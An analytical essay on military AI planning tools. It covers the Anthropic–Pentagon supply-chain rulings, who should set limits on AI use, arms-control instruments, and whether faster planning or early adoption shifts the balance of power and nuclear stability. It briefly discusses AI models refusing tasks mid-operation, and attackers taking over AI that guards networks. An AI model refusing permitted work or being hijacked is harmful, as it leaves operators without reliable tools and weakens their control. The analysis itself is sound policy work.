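Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Lin found that officials had used the law to retaliate against Anthropic for publicly criticising the government, and had given the company no chance to respond. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, Anthropic won four of its five claims.

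Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. But days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to provide its technology, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin also found no backdoor through which the company could reach models on national security systems.

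On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other law. That law covers manipulation by "any person", so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't change the model after delivery, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The judges also held that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures, but that this didn't change the result.

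Both rulings can stand. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, while the broader designation remains blocked. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the Washington ruling doesn't bar the company from the rest of the federal government.

The Pentagon has some reason to worry, because a model that refuses a task mid-operation has failed, whatever its maker intended. But testers can look for refusals beforehand, and a fixed copy of the model won't learn new ones until someone replaces it. The majority's reasoning is also very broad. Developers train every major commercial model to refuse some requests, so it could apply to any supplier that fell out with the Pentagon.

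Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Foretek (2026) in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The government opposed it on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court seems not to have decided by early December.

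### Should suppliers, governments or legislatures set the limits?

Suppliers know best where their models fail. A crane maker can state the maximum load without taking control of the building site. Likewise, an AI company can say that its model isn't reliable enough to select targets on its own, and can decline to sell it for that purpose.

But suppliers are badly placed to set lasting limits on the use of force. Nobody elected them, they can change their terms when a large contract is at stake, and the customer can move to a competitor. Suppliers may also be unable to see whether users on a classified network are following the rules.

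An elected government has a much better claim than its suppliers to decide how its forces fight, and it can bind all of them at once. But the Pentagon wants to field these tools quickly, and it can rewrite its own rules without telling the public, as it did with the April targeting guidance.

Legislatures are slow and often lack technical knowledge, so they shouldn't set accuracy thresholds for image recognition. They can settle questions that change less often, such as whether the military may use AI to analyse data on US citizens, and who must approve a strike. They can also require the Pentagon to publish error rates. Suppliers would then be responsible for technical warnings, the Pentagon for procedures, and Congress for limits that should outlast any one contract or administration.

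Congress has done only part of this. It already requires the Pentagon to report deployments of lethal autonomous weapons and changes to Directive 3000.09. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 goes further by requiring a common framework for assessing AI models, whatever their use.

More may follow in the 2027 act. Section 917 of the Senate committee's version, which is covered in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported in October that this provision might not survive in the final act, and it would do little for planning tools if it did. A separate Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers could matter more for those tools, since a planning error is easier to fix once other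 headquarters know about it.

### International rules

Apart from the law of war, international rules on military decision support are voluntary, and binding AI rules mostly exclude defence. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that also sells its model to civilians must follow the Act for its civilian sales, but a European military headquarters can use a military version that does not meet the Act's requirements.

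NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, including lawfulness, accountability, traceability and reliability. They cover planning tools, but NATO has no way to penalise a member that ignores them. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration that names decision support in its definition of military AI. A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has produced similar commitments, but support from the largest powers has declined. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in Spain signed its declaration, but the United States and China did not.

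| Instrument | Legally binding? | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Yes | Yes, through the duties of people who plan attacks |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU | Not if the use is exclusively military |
| Council of Europe AI convention | On states that ratify it | No, it excludes national defence |
| NATO principles | No | Yes |
| US-led declaration of 2023 | No | Yes |
| UN General Assembly resolution of 2024 on military AI | No | Yes |
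| UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons | No treaty yet | Only where the software forms part of such a weapon |

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and still have no agreed definition. The talks work by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. Even if adopted, a treaty would probably not cover software that recommends a target to a person.

Extending a treaty to such software would be difficult, because inspectors can't count it as they count missiles, and the same program may plan both food deliveries and air strikes. An agreement on conduct would be more practical. States could promise to check every fixed target against a recent image, keep logs of what the software recommended, and publish the findings when a strike kills civilians. Outsiders could at least verify that the findings were published.

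## Would adoption shift the balance of power before more capable systems arrive?

Governments will hesitate to accept shared limits on planning tools if they think the country with the best tools will dominate the others. The Iran war can't show whether having the best tools leads to dominance, because the United States was far stronger than Iran before it had any of them. Arithmetic and the history of earlier technologies are more useful for judging this.

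### How much does faster planning add?

Better planning can make a force stronger by helping it act sooner, keep more of its equipment ready, waste less fuel and transport, and run smaller headquarters that are harder to find.

As with Maven's target lists in the Iran war, the gain from speed depends on how much of the whole job the software speeds up. If planning takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole operation becomes

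1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Take an operation that lasts ten hours, two of which go on planning. Software that plans ten times as fast cuts those two hours to 12 minutes, but trucks take as long to load as before and aircraft take as long to fly. The operation now lasts eight hours and 12 minutes, so it runs only about 1.22 times as fast.

| Planning's share of the time | Speed-up if planning is ten times as fast | Speed-up if planning is instant |
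|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5 |

Shipping a division across an ocean belongs near the top of this table, or above it, and giving a new target to an aircraft in flight belongs near the bottom.

Even a small gain in speed can matter when there is a deadline. If a strike takes 70 minutes from detection to impact, it will miss a launcher that drives away after an hour. A strike 1.22 times as fast takes 57 minutes and hits, but it would still miss a launcher that leaves after half an hour.

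Readiness may be worth more than speed. If better forecasts of failures let an air force fly 66 of its 100 fighters instead of 60, it can fly 10% more aircraft. Under Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, fighting strength grows with the square of numbers, so the air force would be 21% stronger. The law assumes that every aircraft can engage every enemy aircraft, so the real gain would probably be smaller. The armed services also haven't yet shown that their forecasts raise readiness.

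Cutting waste helps most when transport is scarce. According to the Hoover Institution, the US Ready Reserve Force provides nearly half of the government-owned shipping for a sudden deployment and has 44 vessels, down from 102 in 1994. If software let each ship carry 10% more, the fleet would gain the equivalent of about four ships. That would help, but it would replace few of the 58 ships lost since 1994.

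Cutting a brigade headquarters from 60 people to 12 frees only 48 soldiers, about 1% of a brigade of 4,000, so most of the benefit comes from making the headquarters harder to find.

If each of these four improvements made a force 10% more effective and the gains multiplied, the force would be about 46% more effective. That could decide a war between evenly matched armies, but it wouldn't let an army defeat one five times as strong.

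### What does adoption cost?

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, explains who gains from a new military technology by how much money it requires, especially for hardware, and how much an organisation has to change to use it, including which jobs carry prestige. Rich countries can afford the technology and still fail to make the changes. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but, as the world's best battleship navy, saw it mainly as a base for aircraft that would spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields.

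Horowitz argues that if military AI tools stay close to commercial ones, they will spread quickly and any lead will be short. If the important tools have no civilian equivalent, or need computing power that few can afford, the leaders will keep their advantage for longer. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz leans towards the first outcome and expects AI's general-purpose character to limit first-mover advantages in most areas.

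Eight years later, both futures have partly come true. The language models on GenAI.mil are adapted commercial products, and rivals can buy or build similar ones. Maven's data feeds are much harder to copy because they depend on satellites, secret networks and years of work.

The threat to high-status jobs also helps to explain what has spread so far. Horowitz thought Project Maven would be fairly easy to adopt because software that sorts drone footage doesn't threaten any of those jobs. Drafting reports with a chatbot doesn't either, and it has spread quickly. Cutting a headquarters by four-fifths would threaten many colonels' jobs, and War on the Rocks is still asking the Pentagon to try it in a single headquarters.

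### The electricity precedent

Ding, a political scientist, thinks widespread use of a technology matters more than inventing it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, across many industries rather than by dominating a few leading industries (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*).

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, apply the idea to armed forces. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect military power over decades through many small improvements, with much of the effect coming from higher industrial productivity. An army therefore gains most if it can draw on a strong civilian industry. A rival may copy one product quickly but still lack the engineers to use it widely, which contradicts the view that commercial AI will equalize military power.

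Their main case compares Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military paid for electrical research, trained scientists and built excellent electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and relied on imported parts, which the war cut off. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. German forces intercepted Russian orders and captured about 100,000 men.

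Ding and Dafoe try to rule out general backwardness as the cause by showing that Russia kept much closer to Britain in submarines, which need a narrower set of skills. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Britain had sent only a small part of its fleet to the Baltic, where its submarines sank 15 merchant ships and one class of Russian submarines sank eight. Russia also failed to encrypt its orders partly because of poor training, which more electrical companies wouldn't necessarily have prevented. The case supports Ding and Dafoe's argument, but they accept that it is only one case.

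Their timetable also looks too slow for software. They suggest that AI could take until around the 2050s to have its full military effect, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. Factories had to replace machines and rearrange floors to use electric motors, whereas the Pentagon needed only a web portal to give its staff language models. But progress has been much slower on joining up data, retraining staffs and redesigning headquarters, which are the modern equivalent of rearranging the factory.

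The Iran war used up missiles that will take years to replace, so AI that helped a factory build interceptors twice as fast might add more to American power than AI that planned how to use them.

### Data and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) separate a decision into parts, including prediction and judgement. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a launcher. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as how many civilian deaths a commander would accept to destroy it. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI makes prediction easier and therefore makes good data and judgement more valuable, just as cheaper bread raises demand for butter.

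They sort military work by these two requirements.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People do better: strategy and command |

The evidence from trials and the Iran war mostly fits this table. AI tools have done best at well-defined jobs with prepared data and worst at strategic advice. The Minab strike belongs in the top right cell, since the staff had a clear goal but an outdated record.

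Language models don't fit the table exactly, because they can also propose goals and draft rules about acceptable harm. A government can copy those drafts, but it still has to decide whether it agrees with them.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack whatever an AI-equipped force depends on. If software gets good at predicting one kind of movement, the enemy will move differently, plant false data or stir up political controversy about the targets. They therefore expect longer and less decisive wars. The abstract of their later article, quoted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), likewise predicts friction and controversy rather than "decisive shifts in military power".

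Cropsey and Peterfi's account of Chinese strategy fits this expectation. They say China would try to keep US forces out of a war over Taiwan by destroying their supplies and forward bases rather than matching them in open combat. Better American targeting would give China more reason to fight that way.

### The United States, China and smaller states

On all three theories, the United States starts with strong advantages. It has the money, a large AI industry and data from a recent war. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding also argues that it is better than China at spreading key technologies. Its main weakness is one that Horowitz associates with leading powers. They tend to believe they are ahead until a war shows that they have failed to reorganise.

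China wants its military to match or surpass the American one by mid-century, and its military sees AI as central to that aim, according to RAND (2026), a US research institute. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far Chinese forces have integrated AI. *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, cites reports that Chinese forces have used DeepSeek's models in hospitals and soldier training, but those uses show little about the use of AI to plan a war.

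The theories differ more on China than on the United States. A centralised military may find it easier to order units to share data, which would reduce the organisational burden of adopting AI. Goldfarb and Lindsay ask whether China's military has the technical skill, flexibility and experience to use AI in wartime. According to War on the Rocks, relying on software to make up for weak officers would make Chinese headquarters an inviting target for deception. But China manufactures far more than the United States, so in a long war even modest AI gains in its factories and shipyards could matter more than better American staff work.

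Wealthy countries with small populations have the most to gain for their size. Horowitz names Australia, Canada and many European states, which struggle to recruit and can replace some labour with technology. But a small army produces little data, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Defense One that allies often lack the resources, experience and scale of the United States. Many will therefore buy American software or connect to American data, which would strengthen the alliance but make its smaller members more dependent on the United States.

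### What can a rival copy?

A trained model is a file, and running it takes far less computing power than training it, as Horowitz pointed out. Developers of open models publish that file, so any government can download it, adapt it and keep using it even if the developer later objects.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the military's leading research institute, had adapted an open model from the American company Meta into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. They used a small, older version of the model and only about 100,000 military dialogues, and there was no sign that any unit relied on the tool. The case shows how easily a model can spread to another country, but not that it is useful to the military there.

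A single server costing a few hundred thousand dollars can run some of the largest open models. The cheapest missile in Cropsey and Peterfi's figures costs $2.6 million. A poor country could therefore afford a capable planning assistant, but not the satellites needed to locate enemy forces.

Complete weapons are much harder to copy than AI models. Gilli and Gilli argued in 2019 that modern weapons had become so complex that China could not easily match them, even with stolen designs. Decision support falls somewhere in between. A rival can get an equally good language model within months, but connecting it to reliable records and secure networks and training staff to use it may take years.

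### Can the other side still hide?

*Beyond Targeting* and most other work on planning tools look at only one side. RAND's January 2026 report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) considers both. The competitions are quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and cyber attack versus cyber defence. The report recommends that the US military use AI in ways that rely on large numbers, deception, local initiative and resistance to cyber attack.

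The researchers expect AI to help both those hiding forces and those looking for them. Searchers can combine satellite images, radar and radio signals faster, but hiders can use AI to coordinate decoys, generate false radio traffic and move when no satellite is overhead. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports their conclusion that the fog of war will persist and may even thicken.

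One of their arguments is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because finding the best route for a delivery truck is also NP-hard, and companies still find good routes every day.

Their other argument, that no computer can use information it doesn't have, is much stronger. If 20 real launchers and 180 decoys look identical to every available sensor, even a perfect analyst has only a one in ten chance of picking a real one. Hitting all 200 would take ten missiles for each launcher destroyed, which would quickly exhaust a force already short of them. A better sensor could restore the finder's advantage, but the gain would come from new hardware, and the hider could then improve its decoys.

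The report also finds that AI won't make one central commander the best arrangement. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, so forces will still need senior leaders to set objectives and local ones to decide how to meet them. This limits how much power an excellent planning system at headquarters could add.

### Could one state dominate all the others?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He was concerned with a system that improves so quickly that its developer gains such a lead before anyone can respond. A rival six months behind has no chance of catching up if the critical improvement takes a week, but a good chance if it takes ten years.

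By that logic, AI without self-improvement shouldn't produce such an advantage, since rivals would have time to catch up, steal the technology or form an alliance. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, argued in 2019 that even a gradual transition could let one group dominate, because faster progress makes a lead of a given length more valuable. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a two-year lead would be like a 20-year lead today. Air forces with a 20-year lead have won very one-sided wars.

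That is a good reason not to assume that gradual change is safe. But the argument holds only if AI speeds up technology in general, including weapons and the factories that make them, and a tool that helps staffs write plans doesn't do that. Without that speedup, a two-year lead is worth only two years of ordinary progress, and a rival may need just months to get a comparable model.

Kokotajlo later cited the small Spanish and Portuguese expeditions of the 1500s, which used a modest technological lead, experience and a talent for exploiting local divisions to gain control of much larger societies. These examples show that conquest doesn't always need overwhelming force. But the Spanish in Mexico depended on tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large share of their opponents. Unlike the Aztec rulers, a modern government also knows who its rivals are and roughly what they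 can do.

Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophic risks, described a more specific route in 2018. The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would combine limited AI tools with its enormous stores of data to gain a decisive advantage. It would then monitor the world and stop anyone from building dangerous superintelligence. Turchin meant this as a safeguard, and it doesn't require self-improving AI.

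The first step is the weak one, because a government could know what every rival is doing and still be unable to stop them. If its intelligence service learned that another nuclear power was building a forbidden data centre, the government would still have to choose between diplomacy, sabotage and a war that could destroy its own cities.

An attacker would also face physical obstacles. It would need enough missiles for several wars at once, and factories can't produce them as quickly as software can be deployed. It would have to move and feed its forces across oceans. The Pacific region alone covers more than 100 million square kilometres, as Cropsey and Peterfi note. Controlling a defeated country would then require soldiers for years. Even Iran, a much weaker state without nuclear weapons, hit back.

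These obstacles affect cyberattack the least, because software can cross an ocean in a second. An attacker that found flaws in every rival's networks might disable them all at once. The RAND researchers think AI could eventually favour the defender by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws. They also warn that attackers could take over the AI that guards a network. Attackers may well gain more from AI in the years before old code is replaced. But a disabled network usually comes back within days or weeks, and the victim may still have its nuclear weapons.

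Horowitz doubted that even the first country to develop general AI could lock in its lead, because others would probably catch up before it did. The less capable tools that armed forces use today seem very unlikely to give a state a decisive strategic advantage, which would require the ability to remove its rivals' nuclear weapons.

### Finding hidden nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence rests on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. States protect that ability by putting missiles on trucks and submarines that the enemy can't locate. AI that combines images, signals and past movements could make these vehicles easier to find. Lieber and Press argued as early as 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces more vulnerable.

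A disarming attack has to be almost perfect. Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At 99% per launcher, it rises to about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance that at least one launcher survives and could destroy a city. If the attacker's errors share a cause, such as a new type of decoy, many launchers could survive, and the attacker might not find out until after it had attacked.

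Faster planning makes the search easier. A truck that drives at 40 km/h can be anywhere within 40 kilometres of its last known position after an hour, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If planning took 12 minutes of that hour and became ten times as fast, the missile would arrive after about 49 minutes and the area would shrink by a third, to about 3,400 square kilometres. Roads and hills would reduce it further. But 3,400 square kilometres is still far too large for one warhead, so the attacker would need to watch the truck almost continuously.

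Submarines are even harder to find. A day after its last detection, a submarine moving quietly at five knots could be anywhere within about 220 kilometres of that spot, an area larger than England. AI can pick faint sounds out of noise, but only where someone has placed a sensor.

Even a mistaken fear that hidden forces are becoming visible could do harm. A government that thinks it might lose its missiles has reason to build more, keep them on higher alert or let local commanders fire them if communications fail. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that AI breakthroughs could bring new instability as China's growing arsenal turns a two-sided nuclear rivalry into a three-sided one. A force large enough to reassure one power against both rivals can then look threatening to each of them.

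Ordinary planning tools can add to this problem by accident. A staff using one to target an enemy's radars and command posts in a conventional campaign may hit some that also serve the enemy's nuclear forces. RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* treats the offence-defence balance, escalation and nuclear stability as connected for similar reasons. A planning tool should therefore flag such sites, and a senior official should decide whether to strike them.

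### Minutes to decide

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one launched from a submarine close to the coast could arrive much sooner. In that time officers have to detect it, rule out a mistake and reach the president. AI could give leaders more time to decide by confirming or dismissing an alarm faster. It could also leave them less time if they believe the other side's faster planning means they must act at once.

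False alarms are the main reason for caution. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had registered reflected sunlight as launches.

Even a very accurate machine wouldn't remove the need for that kind of judgement. Suppose serious false alarms occur once a year, and the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 10,000 a year. If a separate AI check that is right 99% of the time classifies an alarm as genuine, the odds of a real attack rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, so the alarm is still almost certainly false. These figures are invented, but the result holds whenever real attacks are much rarer than the machine's mistakes. The chance of a real attack would be higher during a war, so an alarm the machine confirmed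 would be more likely to be genuine.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should make such decisions. Russia has made no comparable commitment.

The promises are worth having because they make it harder for any of these governments to openly let a machine decide to launch. But nobody can verify that governments keep them, and they cover only the final decision, so a president who orders a launch because software reported an attack has still kept the promise. A stronger commitment would also cover warning and planning, for example by requiring evidence from two kinds of sensor and an officer who can explain that evidence without relying on the AI's summary.

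### Fear of falling behind

Armed forces worldwide are increasing their investments in AI, according to Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Horowitz expected pressure to invest whether the technology spread quickly or slowly. Slow spread would let a lead last, so each side would fear the other gaining one, while quick spread would mean each side had to keep investing to avoid falling behind.

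AI worsens fears of a shift in the balance of power because outsiders can't easily measure how far a military has adopted it. Satellites can photograph an aircraft carrier under construction, but they can't show whether a headquarters has installed a better model or whether its staff trust it, so rivals tend to assume the worst.

The Cold War shows how costly that can be. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles, and the United States built hundreds of its own. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a few. Photographs could not settle a similar argument about planning software, but governments could reduce the uncertainty by letting foreign officers watch exercises or by publishing error rates.

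Leaders who fear falling behind may also deploy tools too early. Hegseth's strategy openly accepts that risk. The risk is not worth taking if the advantage a rival would gain is small, and for planning tools it often will be, judging by the arithmetic of speed. If two countries each rushed an unreliable system into service, neither would gain much on the other, and both would be more likely to start a war by mistake.

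### Could better information steady a crisis?

Many crises have been dangerous because leaders knew too little. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and officials brought Boris Yeltsin the briefcase he would have used to order a launch. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. A system that linked diplomatic notices to radar tracks could have identified the rocket within seconds.

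During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, some of John F. Kennedy's advisers favoured an invasion. They didn't know that Soviet forces on the island had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons. Better intelligence would have given them a strong reason to hold back.

AI could also show that a rival is not preparing an attack. Before an attack, trains would carry fuel to the rival's bases and hospitals would stock blood. A nervous government could use an AI system to check hundreds of such signs every hour and see that none has changed. This works best when the rival wants to reassure others and lets them watch. A rival that does plan to attack would try to make everything look normal.

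A government may feel safer if it knows where its rival's launchers are, but that knowledge can make the rival feel less safe. Both sides may be more secure if neither can see all of the other's nuclear forces. Information about accidents, civilian launches and the absence of attack preparations is less likely to cause this problem, so governments could share it even with an enemy.

### Do early adopters keep their lead?

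An army that starts using AI early accumulates labelled images, records of which forecasts were right, secure connections and officers who know what to ask, all of which can help it use a later model. If it takes an army three years to join up its data, a rival that starts only when a much better model appears may spend three years catching up.

Maven has begun to create such a base. Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems and that the most successful organisations had changed how they work instead of just automating their old work. Commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now see them within minutes, with possible targets already marked.

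Whether the advantage lasts depends on what the army has built. Records and connections should keep their value when a new model arrives, if they are accurate and in a format other software can read. Instructions written for one model's quirks may be worthless a year later.

Early adopters can also commit to a poor choice. Ding and Dafoe describe how the US Army fitted its coastal forts with direct current in the 1890s, while civilian industry was moving to alternating current. The Army eventually switched because running a separate system cost too much. It would have avoided the expense by waiting.

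The Pentagon faces a similar risk with licensed software. Stanley prefers to pay for a licence and let the supplier handle development, so that staffs get improvements quickly. The dispute with Anthropic showed that the Pentagon could order a language model removed from its systems within months. Replacing Palantir's platform would be much harder, because the data model, the screens and the users' habits all depend on it.

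Latecomers can learn from others' mistakes. Stanley said the Pentagon was helping allies avoid errors it had already made, and rivals can read about many of those errors in newspapers and audit reports. A latecomer can also start with newer models and cleaner data formats. It can't get wartime experience that way, although experience of one enemy may mislead a staff fighting a different one.

A system produced by recursive self-improvement might shrink the early adopter's lead further. If it could read badly formatted spreadsheets and connect databases by itself, work that took the Pentagon years might take a newcomer weeks. It could not supply observations that nobody had made, so an army with ten years of sensor records would still know things that a newcomer did not. Errors in existing records would carry over too, and a more capable planner might act on them before anyone could correct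 them.

The Pentagon could test how dependent it is on its current software by moving one Maven task, such as producing the daily list of delayed cargo flights, to another supplier's. If the move takes a few days, the Pentagon can adopt better systems as they appear. If it takes a year, part of what gave it an early lead will be slowing its switch to newer ones.
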